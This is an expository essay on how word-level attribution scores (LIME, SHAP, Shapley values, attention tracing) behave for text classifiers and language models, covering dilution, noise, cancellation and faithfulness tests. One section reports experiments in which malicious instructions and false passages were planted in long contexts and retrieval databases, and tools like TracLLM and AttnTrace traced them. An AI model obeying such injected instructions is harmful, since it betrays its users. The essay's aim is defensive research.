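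A start token also lets a transformer add word weights. If n words and the start token get equal attention, the average contains the sum of the word weights divided by n + 1, and the start token's share, 1/(n + 1). Dividing the first number by the second gives the sum. A large enough feed-forward network, the part of the layer that follows attention, can approximate that division for texts up to a fixed length.

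Leemann and colleagues accept that position embeddings could help in theory, but argue that the feed-forward network would have to undo the softmax for every possible text. The number of texts grows exponentially with length, far beyond what such a network could store. This argument seems too strong, because a network that can divide doesn't need to store each text. Their experiments are better evidence that transformers don't learn to add in practice, at least when trained on a modest number of positive and negative labels.

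Counting gets harder in long texts. *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (2023) proves that a GPT-style model without position embeddings can recover each token's position from the start token. But *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) points out that this positional signal has the form 1/t at position t. It changes by about 0.009 between positions 10 and 11, but by only about 0.000001 between positions 1,000 and 1,001.

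*Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) proves a related result for models whose position signals fade with distance. As a text grows, repeating its last token changes the final representation less and less, until rounding can make the texts with and without the repeated token identical to the model. In the paper's experiments, Gemini 1.5 answered "100" unusually often when asked to count the ones in long sequences. So the theorem describes long repetitive texts quite well, even for models outside its assumptions.

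How tokens are removed also matters. Deleting a token shortens the text, but replacing it with a mask symbol keeps the length fixed, and at a fixed length n a transformer can add easily. If attention gives every token a weight of 1/n, multiplying the average by n gives the sum. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) includes a one-layer transformer with 760 parameters and position embeddings that learned to add and subtract two whole numbers between −9 and 9 with almost no error, even on pairs absent from its training data. There are only 722 such problems, but the example shows that attention doesn't rule out addition at a fixed length.

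*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* works out what LIME measures in a similar setting. Its classifier has one layer of attention with position embeddings, and LIME replaces each removed word with an unknown token, so the length stays the same. For long texts of distinct words, LIME's score for a word is roughly proportional to the following difference:

(attention × value of the word) − (attention × value of the unknown token in its place)

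Here "value" means the effect of the token's value vector on the output. A single LIME score therefore combines the two quantities that SLALOM separates. The formula closely matched LIME's scores for a review of 99 tokens. It can fail when a text consists mostly of a few repeated words, a case that Leemann and colleagues also use in their proof.

Neither LIME nor SHAP requires the model to be additive across all texts. LIME's approximation can be good around one text even if no single set of weights works for every text, and Shapley values are well defined for any model. In the SLALOM example, the +0.20 for "the" is a correct average of its effects, although removing "the" from the full text raises the output slightly.

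The theorem matters more when people use the scores as fixed word weights. Someone who finds a score of +0.5 for "perfect" in one review cannot assume that a second "perfect" would add another 0.5, or that the word would get +0.5 in a longer review. Every deletion also changes the weights of the remaining words, so adding up the scores of several words is a risky way to predict the effect of deleting them all.

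Researchers have continued to use additive scores for single inputs. *ContextCite* (2024) fits a sparse linear model to the effects of removing sentences from a language model's context. It reports that the linear model predicts those effects well after relatively few runs because only a few sentences usually matter. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) still treats tokens as players and the model's prediction as the payoff, and adds games based on attention weights. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) also keeps the linear form, but predicts the coefficients from the model's attention weights, mainly to avoid the computation needed to fit them separately for each text.

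## How can many small scores outweigh one large one?

Completeness fixes the sum of a text's Shapley values but not how many tokens contribute to it. In a long text, many small scores can add up to more than the largest single score.

In an invented film review of 400 tokens, "superb" scores +1.5 in log-odds of "positive", and each of the other 399 tokens scores −0.005. The small scores add up to −1.995, so the total is −0.495. If the baseline has log-odds of zero, the classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.38 and classifies the review as negative, although the largest score is positive and 300 times the size of any other.

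A display that colours words by their scores would show one bright word in a nearly white text, and most readers would expect the review to be classified as positive. With the same scores per token, the positive and negative scores would balance at 301 tokens, and any shorter review would be classified as positive.

### Accumulation, cancellation, noise and dilution

Sometimes the small scores are correct, because the model adds up weak evidence. Naive Bayes, a classic text classifier, starts with the overall odds that a review is positive and multiplies them by a factor for each word. The factor is the word's frequency in positive training reviews divided by its frequency in negative ones. A word that is 0.5% rarer in positive reviews than in negative ones has a factor of 0.995, whose logarithm is about −0.005. If a review has 399 such words, their factors multiply to 0.135, which more than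 offsets a factor of 4.48 for "superb".

The log-odds of naive Bayes are a sum, so when words are removed by deleting them, each word's Shapley value is exactly the logarithm of its factor. The 399 weak words do cause the negative verdict, and an explanation that showed only "superb" would be misleading. Naive Bayes may still be wrong about the review, because it treats words as independent and can count the same evidence many times, but the scores would still correctly describe how it reached its verdict.

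A small score can also result from large effects that cancel out. In *Wait, It's All Token Noise?*, Mohammadi (2024) had a language model choose between two flights and added "only" before the cheaper price in 1,024 versions of the prompt that differed in small details of wording and layout. The word made the model more likely to choose the cheaper flight in 347 versions and less likely in 429, and it had no effect in the other 248. Its average effect was −0.01 log-odds. Scores of different tokens can cancel in the same way when added up over a paragraph.

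Sampling also adds error, because programs estimate Shapley values from a limited number of coalitions. If each small score in the 400-token review has an independent standard error of 0.05, the sum of all 399 has a standard error of 0.05 × √399, or about 1.0. The sum of −1.995 is then only about two standard errors from zero, and each score is a tenth the size of its standard error.

The errors are usually not independent, though, because Kernel SHAP's estimates also satisfy completeness. If the score for "superb" is 0.05 too high, the sum of the other 399 scores must be 0.05 too low, which is much more accurate than it would probably be if the errors were independent. The constraint reduces the error less when the sum covers only part of a text. If all 400 errors are about 0.05 and equally correlated, the sum over half the tokens still has an error of about 0.5.

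Sampling errors also change the ranking of small scores. Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, ran Kernel SHAP five times on 500 restaurant reviews, using a different random seed each time. With 200 samples per review, the rank correlation between runs averaged 0.16, and two runs shared only about one of their top five tokens. With 8,000 samples, the correlation rose to 0.63, but each review took about two minutes. Rankings were less stable for longer texts. When most scores are tiny, even tiny errors can reorder them. With only 25 samples per review, the mean squared difference between runs rounded to 0.00, but the rank correlation was 0.04.

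Dilution occurs when a token has a large effect in only a few coalitions, as with redundant passages or words that affect the output only in combination. Suppose a price changes the log-odds by 2, but only if nine other words are present to explain what it refers to. The price then gets a score of only 0.2 and the nine other words share the remaining 1.8, so dilution lowers the important token's score and adds to the small ones.

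### Comparing the sums with deletions

A few extra model runs can help to tell these cases apart:

1. Delete all the small-scored tokens together and record how much the output changes.
2. Restore them, delete the large-scored token alone, and record the change again.
3. Compare both changes with the sums of the scores.

The table applies this check to two invented classifiers. Both assign the full review log-odds of −0.495, and both have the same Shapley values, +1.5 for "superb" and −0.005 for every other token.

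| Log-odds of "positive" | Only "superb" left | Only "superb" deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted from the scores | +1.5 | −1.995 |
| Classifier that adds up word weights | +1.5 | −1.995 |
| Classifier in which other words weaken "superb" | +2.895 | −0.6 |

In the last row, the effect of "superb" falls evenly from 2.895 when it stands alone to 0.105 when all the other words are present. Its Shapley value is the average of these effects, 1.5. Deleting the word from the full review changes the log-odds by only 0.105, so the score is about 14 times its effect on this review. A similar pattern is plausible in a transformer, where all the tokens share a fixed amount of attention.

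If the effect of deleting a group of tokens matches the sum of their scores, the small scores probably reflect real accumulation. A mismatch points to interactions, including dilution, or to estimation errors. Rerunning the explainer with a new seed helps identify estimation errors, because the scores will change while the deletion effects stay the same. Deleting the tokens with positive scores separately from those with negative scores can reveal cancellation.

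Deleting 399 of 400 tokens also leaves a very unusual input, so a mismatch may only show how the model handles one-word reviews. A less extreme test deletes the small-scored tokens in random batches of 40. If the scores are right, deleting each batch should raise the log-odds by about 0.2. This tests the sums rather than the individual scores, but when scores are as small as −0.005, usually only the sums matter.

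### Two film reviews

The documentation for SHAP's text display includes reviews classified by a DistilBERT sentiment model. In one review, of the series *Bromwell High*, a block of 82 tokens scores +1.306. None of the other 24 pieces scores more than 0.4 in either direction, but they add up to −2.87, so the scores for the whole review total about −1.57.

The classifier's output for this review is −3.73, of which −2.17 comes from the baseline. The masked baseline is as long as the review, and this classifier tends to rate longer reviews as more positive. Part of the output therefore depends on length, which no token's score includes.

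Another review, of a Mel Brooks film, has these scores among others:

| Piece of text | Score |
|---|---|
| "But" | +2.490 |
| "lovable" | +2.385 |
| "impressive" | +2.222 |
| "is", before "truly impressive" | +1.676 |
| "society" | −0.958 |
| "Many of the jokes fall flat." | −0.775 |
| Full stop after a long aside | −0.511 |
| The long aside itself, 27 tokens | −0.167 |
| "truly" | −0.004 |

"But" has the highest score in the review, although it expresses no opinion. It comes just after the complaint about the jokes, so the classifier may treat it as a sign that praise will follow. The score doesn't show whether "But" would matter in a review without a complaint.

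The full stop is harder to interpret. Its score is three times that of the aside before it, in which the reviewer calls some people idiots. Masking the full stop might damage the sentence structure, or the full stop might carry information about the words before it. Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) found in *AttnTrace* that attention in long prompts tends to concentrate on a few tokens, such as full stops, and suspect that language models use these tokens to collect information about a sentence. That could explain the full stop's score of −0.511, but they studied other models.

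Five pieces of this review score above 1 and add up to +10.09. The other 20 add up to −4.29, which is larger in magnitude than any single score. A reader who looked only at the brightest words would therefore greatly overestimate the total of +5.81.

Some pieces are long because the program merges tokens that interact strongly or leaves a passage whole to save model runs. In a third review, a block of 157 tokens scores −0.086. The display doesn't show whether the classifier barely responds to any of those words or responds strongly to several whose effects cancel.

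### Is "token noise" a fact about the model?

Mohammadi uses "token noise" for cases in which words that carry little information strongly influence a language model's choice. In the original study, three Llama 2 models chose between a $400 flight that takes seven hours and a $600 flight that takes five. For the largest model, the words with the highest absolute Shapley values were "flights" and the two uses of "Flight". The opening "The" scored almost as high as the price of the second flight.

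A revision from November 2026 tests four newer models on flights, hotels and smartphones. In one question, flight A costs $200 and takes five hours, while flight B costs $350 and takes two. Mohammadi divided the prompt into 49 pieces and added up their absolute Shapley values. For the model Muse Glimmer, the two prices and two travel times accounted for only 11.2% of the total. The "B." at the end of the instruction to answer with A or B had the largest score.

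Some of this sensitivity clearly comes from the model and can be seen without an attribution method. Adding four zero-width spaces, which are invisible to a reader, raised Muse Glimmer's probability of choosing flight A from 0.438 to 0.531, and adding a fifth lowered it to 0.500. For another model, Gemma 4 12B, adding five blank lines lowered the same probability from 0.915 to 0.593. Mohammadi read these probabilities directly from the models, so the changes are not sampling errors.

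The 11.2% depends much more on the explainer. If all 49 pieces had the same score, the four prices and travel times would get 8.2% of the total, so their average score was about 1.4 times that of the other pieces. Mohammadi points out that even if each of the four had ten times the score of every other piece, they would hold only 47%.

Dilution also lowers the share, because underscores replace the missing words and "$200" means little in a prompt of mostly underscores. The absolute Shapley values of the prices and times were between 0.03 and 0.37, but removing any one of them from the full prompt changed the log-odds by 1.50 to 2.31. On the ten flight questions where one option was better in some respect and worse in none, all four models gave that option a probability above 0.9, so they evidently use the prices and times. Even so, removing "or" from the instruction changed Muse Glimmer's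 log-odds by 3.06, more than removing any price or time did.

Estimation noise explains little of the result. Mohammadi lists standard errors of at most 0.05 for this prompt. If the other 45 pieces all had true scores of zero, errors of that size would give them a combined absolute score of about 1.8, but their actual total is about 6.3.

Grouping the words has a much larger effect. For the model Qwen 3.8 27B, Mohammadi calculated the median share of the prices and times over 16 flight questions:

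| How the prompt is divided | Share of prices and times |
|---|---|
| 49 separate words and values | 19.1% |
| Ten phrases, such as "costs $200" | 40.8% |
| Four values, with all other words as one piece | 64.7% |

In the middle row, the share includes the words around each value. In the last row, positive and negative effects cancel within the single large piece, and that piece gets less of the credit for interactions. If a price has an effect only when nine other words are present, it gets a tenth of the credit when all ten are separate and half when the nine form one piece. By contrast, changing the removal rule or the output scale kept the share between 16.4% and 24.6%.

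The invisible characters therefore show a weakness in the models that should worry researchers who use them to simulate customers. The low percentages are weaker evidence, because the same model can give 19% or 65% on the same questions.

### What the common remedies give up

Summing absolute values stops positive and negative scores from cancelling, but the sum no longer measures the combined effect. In Mohammadi's flight question, ten small edits to the wording and layout have absolute Shapley values that add up to 1.16, but making all ten edits together changes the log-odds by 0.50.

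Taking absolute values also makes random errors look like importance, because errors in both directions count as positive. In the 400-token review, the true absolute values of the 399 small scores add up to about 2. If each estimate had a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.05, the estimated absolute values would add up to about 16. The share of "superb" would fall from 43% to about 9%, even if its own score were exact.

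Sparse regression, which LIME uses to select words, sets small scores to zero. Suppose the classifier adds up word weights, each word is present in half of the samples, independently of the others, and the regression keeps only "superb". The intercept then absorbs the average effect of the dropped words, about −1.0, and the surrogate predicts log-odds of +0.50 for the full review instead of −0.495. The sign is wrong because the surrogate no longer counts the full combined effect of the dropped words. Sparse regression works better when only a few parts of the input matter, as ContextCite found for sentences.

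Showing only the top ten scores hides the same evidence. Adding a line for the remainder, such as "399 other tokens: −1.995", fixes this. The list stays short, and its entries add up to the correct total.

Combining the scores into groups requires a rule. Suppose "superb" is in a sentence of 20 tokens, and the rest of the review has 380:

| Rule | Sentence with "superb" | Rest of the review |
|---|---|---|
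| Sum | +1.405 | −1.900 |
| Mean | +0.070 | −0.005 |
| Score with the largest absolute value | +1.500 | −0.005 |
| Sum of absolute values | 1.595 | 1.900 |

Only the sum of a group's token scores preserves completeness, so it is the right choice for explaining the model's output, but it favours long groups. The mean is better for finding the passage with the strongest evidence per token, but it gives a low score to a sentence with one decisive word and many neutral ones. Taking the largest score picks out the decisive word but discards the rest, so a single bad estimate can determine the result.

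SHAP's documentation ranks tokens across ten reviews in two ways, by the sum of their absolute scores and by their largest absolute score in any one review. The sum favours common words such as "a", while the maximum can highlight a word that scored high in only one review. Before either ranking, SHAP divides the score of a large group of tokens equally among them. In the Mel Brooks review, a 15-token passage that begins "Sure, its flawed" scores −0.627, so "flawed" and "its" each get −0.042.

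### Averaging only the largest contributions

TracLLM deals with dilution by changing the average inside the Shapley value. It looks for the K passages that did most to produce a language model's answer, with K usually set to 5:

1. Divide the context into at most 2K groups of passages.
2. Add the groups in random orders and record how much each one raises the probability of the answer. Score each group by the average of its largest 20% of contributions, which means the top four out of 20 orders.
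3. Keep the K groups with the highest scores, split each in half, and repeat until every group is a single passage.
4. Run the search again with leave-one-out scores and with each group tested alone. Give each passage the highest of its three scores, after doubling the leave-one-out score.

Trimming does not preserve completeness. In the earlier example about the heights of Alice and Charlie, the two passages' Shapley values add up to 0.55, the total increase in probability, but their trimmed scores are 0.45 each and add up to 0.90.

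The trimmed average is also biased towards parts of the input that sometimes raise the output, even if they lower it just as often. "Only" made the cheaper flight more likely in about a third of the prompt versions, so the average of its largest 20% of effects would be positive, although its overall average was −0.01. If the classifier for the 400-token review added up word weights, each word would make the same contribution in every order, so trimming wouldn't change the scores.

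Losing completeness matters less to an investigator looking for a malicious passage than to someone explaining a total score. In *Epistemic values in feature importance methods*, Hancox-Li and Kumar (2021) argue that no property of an explanation is desirable in every context. They also note that some game theorists considered certain Shapley axioms merely convenient.

Wang and colleagues tested TracLLM on two kinds of attack. On MuSiQue, they inserted a malicious instruction five times into documents of about 11,000 words. On HotpotQA, they added five false passages to a search database and gave the model the 50 passages retrieved for each question. Each method had to select five passages. The table shows the share of those that were malicious and the time per answer. The table also includes AttnTrace, which its developers tested on the same data.

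| Method | MuSiQue | Time | HotpotQA | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 192 s | 0.27 | 27 s |
| LIME | 0.72 | 411 s | 0.74 | 170 s |
| Shapley, 5 or 10 orders | 0.68 | 456 s | 0.75 | 146 s |
| Shapley, 20 orders | 0.95 | 1,876 s | 0.78 | 282 s |
| Each passage alone | 0.94 | 4 s | 0.77 | 2 s |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 404 s | 0.80 | 135 s |
| AttnTrace | 0.99 | 22 s | 0.95 | 8 s |

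With 20 orders, ordinary Shapley values are about as accurate as TracLLM, so TracLLM's main advantage is that searching in groups saves time. In a separate test on MuSiQue, trimming improved the results only slightly. The largest reported gain from trimming was on another set of questions with five false passages, where precision and recall rose by up to 12 points, from 0.78 to 0.90.

Testing each passage alone does almost as well as TracLLM in much less time, because each malicious passage can usually produce the answer by itself. When the attack needed two passages together, testing them alone found 14% of the injected instructions, while TracLLM found 95%.

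Wang and colleagues also deleted the passages that TracLLM had identified. With three copies of the instruction in each MuSiQue document, the attack succeeded 77% of the time before the deletion and 3% afterwards. This test is much like deleting the high-scoring tokens from a review, and its result supports the ranking even though the scores don't add up to the output.

AttnTrace applies a similar idea to attention weights instead of perturbation scores. For each passage, it averages the weights of only the five tokens that receive the most attention from the answer, so that many weak tokens don't dilute a few important ones. It also repeats the calculation on 30 random selections of 40% of the passages, because several malicious passages divide the attention among themselves and a smaller selection usually contains fewer of them.

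In one comparison with five malicious instructions and smaller selections, averaging the scores of the top five tokens improved precision by 10% and recall by 7% over averaging the scores of all the tokens. These scores rank passages well but, like other attention weights, don't show the direction of an effect.

AttnTrace also needs access to a model's internals, so for closed models such as GPT-5, Wang and colleagues ran the same context and GPT-5's answer through a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, and used its attention weights instead. Deleting the five passages AttnTrace ranked highest lowered the attack's success rate against GPT-5 from 60% to zero.

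## Do token scores predict what the model will do?

In the GPT-5 test, AttnTrace's scores correctly predicted how the model would respond to a change in its input. Many people expect SHAP scores to do the same, so they assume that deleting or weakening a word with a positive score will lower the output.

Bilodeau and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that scores like SHAP's cannot guarantee correct predictions of a model's behavior. Their theorem covers every method that has completeness and linearity, including Shapley values and Integrated Gradients. Linearity means that the scores for the sum of two models are the sums of their scores. If the class of possible models is moderately rich, as it is for neural networks, such scores may be no better than random guessing at predicting how the output responds when a feature changes.

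### Two models with the same scores

Suppose two credit models use only an applicant's income. Both output 0.3 for the baseline income of $30,000 and 0.7 for an applicant who earns $50,000. Completeness requires income's attribution to be +0.4 in both. But model A's output keeps rising with income, while model B's peaks at $45,000 and then falls. A small raise would therefore help the applicant under model A but hurt them under model B.

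Anyone who sees only the +0.4 has to guess the same way for both models. If they guess "a raise will help" with probability p, they are right with probability p for model A and 1 − p for model B. Their average accuracy across the two models is therefore 1/2, the same as a coin toss.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, show that if a model depends on a single input and unused inputs get zero, completeness fixes that input's score at f(x) − f(x′), where x′ is the baseline. Linearity extends this to models that add up a separate curve for each input. Each score then depends only on its curve's values at x and x′, so even with many inputs, the scores don't show whether the output would rise or fall if an input changed slightly.

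This worst-case theorem shows that such pairs of models exist, but not that training usually produces them. Taimeskhanov and Garreau also prove that, for smooth models and under a further continuity condition, all these methods give roughly the gradient times the distance from the baseline. The model's curvature limits the error, which is zero if the model is linear. So the scores can predict small changes well if the model is nearly linear, but you can't tell from the scores whether it is.

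### Deleting a token is a simpler question

Bilodeau and colleagues' proof assumes continuous inputs such as income. They say that rich discrete inputs would work in the same way, and word substitutions are a simple example. In the one-word texts described earlier, a word's score is f(word) − f(mask). This score doesn't constrain the model's output for any other word in the vocabulary, so it cannot predict the output if the writer chose one of those words instead.

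Deletion is different because the token is either present or absent, so leave-one-out gives the exact effect with one extra run.

Shapley values don't reliably give this effect, as "bad" showed in "not bad film". They can even be the same for two models that respond to a deletion in opposite ways. Here are the log-odds that two invented classifiers assign to a review containing "superb" and "flawless":

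| Words kept | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Either one | +0.5 | +1.5 |
| Both | +1 | +1 |

Both words have a Shapley value of +0.5 in classifiers A and B, but deleting one of them lowers A's output by 0.5 and raises B's by 0.5. Classifier B might have learned that reviews with too much praise are often fake.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining exactly what you want to know and then querying the model about it. They report that once the task is clear, repeated queries can do better than complex attribution methods. This can take many queries for continuous inputs, and one of their examples uses about 20,000. To find the effect of deleting one word, following this advice means deleting the word and querying the model again, which is the leave-one-out method.

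*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a separate limit on rankings that should hold across several equally accurate models. Suppose "New" and "York" almost always occur together in the training data. One training run may then produce a model that relies on "New", and another may produce one that relies on "York". If the same ranking is used for both models and puts one word above the other, it will be wrong about at least one of them. Averaging the scores over many models makes the ranking more stable, but it no longer shows which of the two words matters more, and the average doesn't describe any single model.

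### Removing the words with the highest scores

Experiments on faithfulness usually check whether the words with the highest scores matter to the model. Two common measures compare the probability of the predicted class before and after an edit:

- **Comprehensiveness** is the drop in probability after removing the top-scoring words. Higher is better.
- **Sufficiency** is the drop after removing everything except those words. Lower is better, and a negative value means that the model is more confident with those words alone than with the full text.

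Researchers usually average these over several cut-offs. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026), for example, uses the top 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of tokens. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) counts changed predictions instead, so in a two-class task a drop from 0.51 to 0.49 counts but a drop from 0.99 to 0.55 doesn't.

To make a deletion curve, a program removes parts of the input one after another, starting with the highest score, and records the probability after each step. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) does this with the sentences of a prompt, replacing each with end-of-sequence tokens. A smaller area under the curve means the probability fell sooner, so the scores count as more faithful.

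These measures can disagree, even for "not bad film". The classifier's log-odds of +1 for the full phrase correspond to a probability of 0.73. Leave-one-out, LIME and Shapley values all rank "not" first, so they get identical results when the test uses only the top word. With the top two words, the results differ:

| Method | Top two words | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, LIME | "not", "bad" | 0.23 | 0 |
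| Shapley value | "not", "film" | 0.61 | 0.35 |

Shapley values do better on comprehensiveness because removing "not" and "film" leaves only "bad", which the classifier rates as very negative, but worse on sufficiency because keeping only "not film" doesn't preserve the praise.

The ranking here uses signed scores. Sarpong and Commey describe a version that ranks words by absolute score instead. Shapley values would then rank "bad" second and LIME would rank "film" second, so the two methods would swap places in the table.

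### When the test repeats the explanation

No method can score higher than leave-one-out on a comprehensiveness test that removes one word, if the test uses the same removal rule and the same output. Leave-one-out scores each word by the effect of removing it, so the test just repeats the largest of those measurements. A similar circularity probably explains why Pham and colleagues' two tests ranked leave-one-out and input marginalisation differently.

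Some researchers test attributions by checking whether the scores add up to the change in output between the baseline and the input. Sarpong and Commey point out that methods with completeness always pass this test.

The circularity is less serious when the test removes many words together. Leave-one-out removes only one word at a time, so using its scores to predict the effect of removing the ten highest-scoring words together is a real test. The prediction can be wrong if the words interact.

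Testing scores with the same removal rule used to compute them can even be the right choice. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness relative to a chosen family of changes to the input. The scores must predict the effects of those changes within a set tolerance, and the model's training must have included inputs changed in that way. A user who wants to know the effects of masking should therefore test by masking. The paper argues that perturbation methods fail the training condition because their baselines are out-of-distribution. A masking test also doesn't show how well the scores would predict the effects of other edits, such as replacing "good" with "great".

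A test can also favor methods that give higher scores on average, even if those scores are no more accurate. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) examined "soft" versions of the two measures, which keep each word with a probability equal to its score, so methods with higher average scores keep more words. On film reviews, random scores kept about 80 words on average, while most real methods kept between 8 and 21. Random scores got 0.132 on soft sufficiency, where higher is better, and every method except Huang and Chan's own got less than 0.09.

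Huang and Chan's correction raises all of a method's scores to a power chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share of words. With this correction, random scores came last on average for sufficiency. But random scores still beat every real method on comprehensiveness for one of the two language models tested, on a set of short film-review sentences. Huang and Chan plot the results at each share for one dataset, and there most methods beat random scores only when the share was above about half.

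### Searching for the words directly

A program can search for a set of words that does well on these measures by trying different sets. Hase and colleagues compared this approach with attribution methods on six datasets, using BERT classifiers. Each method could run the model about 1,000 times per text, counting gradient calculations as runs.

Random search measures the sufficiency or comprehensiveness of randomly chosen sets of words and returns the best set. Hase and colleagues' own method, parallel local search, starts from ten random sets. It repeatedly tries a neighbouring set and switches to it only if the measure improves. The table shows results, in percentage points, for normally trained classifiers on five of the datasets.

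| Dataset | Sufficiency: LIME | Random search | Local search | Comprehensiveness: LIME | Random search | Local search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 20.0 | −1.5 | −1.7 | 82.2 | 87.4 | 88.0 |
| Yes/no questions (BoolQ) | 2.2 | −0.6 | −1.2 | 52.0 | 55.8 | 72.8 |
| Medical evidence | −16.1 | −17.1 | −20.8 | 47.6 | 42.8 | 56.3 |
| Fact-checking (FEVER) | −0.2 | −1.5 | −2.0 | 33.9 | 32.5 | 37.7 |
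| Reading (MultiRC) | −5.2 | −7.4 | −10.2 | 39.8 | 35.3 | 40.0 |

Only parallel local search consistently beat random search. Among the methods that score individual words, LIME did best, ahead of Integrated Gradients and plain gradients. But random search beat LIME on sufficiency in all five rows. The comparison did not include SHAP.

Random search has an advantage in this comparison because it can check each set of words on the same measure used to compare the methods, whereas LIME uses its runs to fit a linear model and never tests the set it proposes. The comparison is therefore circular and doesn't show that random scores are better than LIME's. It does suggest that someone who needs a short set of words that preserves the prediction should use the 1,000 runs to test candidate sets, because the five words with the highest separate scores may not preserve it together.

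LIME's scores can still help choose which sets of tokens to test. Another method from Hase and colleagues uses a quarter of its runs for LIME and the rest to test sets of tokens, starting with those with the highest total LIME scores. It beat plain LIME on sufficiency in all five datasets, improving the SNLI result from 20.0 to −1.5. On comprehensiveness, it beat plain LIME only on SNLI.

Some of the good results came from how the model reacts to text with words removed. When Hase and colleagues repeated the experiment with classifiers whose training data included such text, random search's comprehensiveness fell on every dataset, by up to 24 points. Unfamiliar inputs make it easier to find a set of words whose removal pushes the model's confidence towards 0 or 1.

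### Rewriting the important words

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, avoid damaged text by having a second language model rewrite the important words. They tested two versions of Gemma-2b, a small text-generating model. One was trained further on each classification task, and the other was a general version that follows instructions. The test works as follows:

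1. Mask the 10% of tokens with the highest scores.
2. Ask the second model, called the editor, to fill the gaps so that the text fits a different label.
3. If Gemma's answer changes, stop. Otherwise, mask another 10% and try again, up to 50%.

A good ranking should let the editor change the answer by rewriting only a few tokens. The table shows the percentage of tokens masked, averaged over three editors. Lower is better. The datasets are short film-review sentences (SST-2), full film reviews (IMDB) and news topics (AG-News).

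| Method | Task-trained: SST-2 | IMDB | AG-News | General: SST-2 | IMDB | AG-News |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient size | 33.5 | 30.6 | 44.0 | 41.2 | 42.8 | 44.5 |
| Leave-one-out | 35.2 | 33.3 | 42.6 | 41.1 | 43.2 | 43.3 |
| Integrated Gradients | 45.1 | 43.4 | 44.8 | 44.7 | 43.5 | 43.2 |
| Kernel SHAP | 45.0 | 43.8 | 44.9 | 43.7 | 43.5 | 42.9 |
| Random | 45.0 | 43.2 | 44.7 | 44.6 | 45.8 | 43.1 |

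Leave-one-out did well on film reviews, but Kernel SHAP was no better than random scores for the task-trained model. For the general model, no method consistently beat random scores on news topics.

Kernel SHAP's result may be partly due to how Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh combined its scores. To explain why the model chose one label over another, they subtracted the other label's scores from the chosen label's. For Kernel SHAP and Integrated Gradients, they first scaled each set of scores to the same overall length, which can reverse a ranking. If two words score 8 and 6 for the chosen label, and 0.5 and 0 for the other, the differences are 7.5 and 6. After scaling, they are −0.2 and 0.6, so the word with the larger effect ranks lower. The two scaled methods were also the two that failed to beat random scores on the task-trained model. Sampling error could have contributed too, since Kernel SHAP's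 rankings are unstable when it uses few samples.

The experiment gives stronger evidence about removal rules. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh counted a text as out-of-distribution if it was less likely under the model than 99% of the original texts. For the general model on SST-2, between 20% and almost 100% of the texts with deleted or masked tokens were out-of-distribution, depending on the rule and the attribution method, compared with at most 11% of the rewritten texts. The attribution methods also ranked similarly under all three editors, but often ranked differently under deletion, mask symbols and attention masks. For the task-trained model, the rankings were mostly similar under all the rules.

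The editor also affects the outcome. It may exploit a shortcut in the model instead of changing the meaning, and it can rewrite words more easily when they have obvious opposites.

### Models with known contributions

Another way to test scores is to explain a model whose correct scores are known. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, built 2,000 formulas that add up separate terms, such as x₁ + log(x₁x₄). They also trained additive models on housing, criminal-justice and credit data and on images of digits, but not on text. When a term contained several features, they compared its value with the sum of those features' scores.

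The errors here are cosine distances, which are zero when two lists of scores have the same proportions. On the tabular data, SHAP's average error was at most 0.003, while LIME's ranged from 0.062 to 0.949. On the digits, SHAP's error was 0.049 and LIME's was 0.253. All the methods did worse on formulas with more features and more interactions.

SHAP's low error is expected in theory. By linearity, exact Shapley values divide each term among only the features in it, and these shares add up to the term's value minus its average. SHAP's remaining errors therefore probably come from estimating the scores. This kind of comparison also cannot show whether a term was divided wrongly among its features, which is the problem that makes the scores for "not" and "bad" misleading.

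These results are compatible with Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem. SHAP can recover the exact contribution of an applicant's income, +0.4 in the earlier example, without showing whether a small raise would help. For a text classifier that adds up word weights, as naive Bayes does, correct scores do predict the effect of deleting words.

### Phrases in financial text

Shapley values can also support reliable predictions about models that are not additive. In *Shapley in Context*, Chen and Guo (2026) study financial text using a version of Shapley values that replaces each phrase with a neutral one, or with nothing, so that every altered sentence remains readable. They prove that if a phrase raises the output compared with its replacement in every context, its score cannot be negative. They also prove that if one phrase gives a higher output than another in the same position in every context,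 its score is at least as high. Both results hold because the score is an average over contexts.

In one example, a general language model classifies the sentence "The company is a leading AI lending marketplace." by industry. Without "AI" and "lending", the model gives technology a probability of 0.24. Adding only "AI" raises this to 0.82, adding only "lending" lowers it to 0.05, and adding both gives 0.56. The table compares Chen and Guo's Shapley values with leave-one-out scores calculated from their probabilities.

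| Word and industry | Shapley value | Leave-one-out score |
|---|---|---|
| "AI", technology | +0.55 | +0.51 |
| "lending", technology | −0.22 | −0.26 |
| "AI", finance | −0.31 | −0.49 |
| "lending", finance | +0.48 | +0.30 |

All four Shapley values have the right sign. The values for technology are also close to the effects of deletion, but the values for finance differ from those effects by about 0.18 because the two words interact more strongly there.

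A phrase that helps in every context is guaranteed a score of at least zero, but a positive score doesn't guarantee that the phrase helps in every context, as classifier B showed. Checking whether a phrase always helps requires only four outputs when there are two phrases, but hundreds of tokens have too many combinations to check. The judgment then has to come from knowledge of the subject, which is difficult because even a usually positive word like "strong" is bad news in "strong competition".

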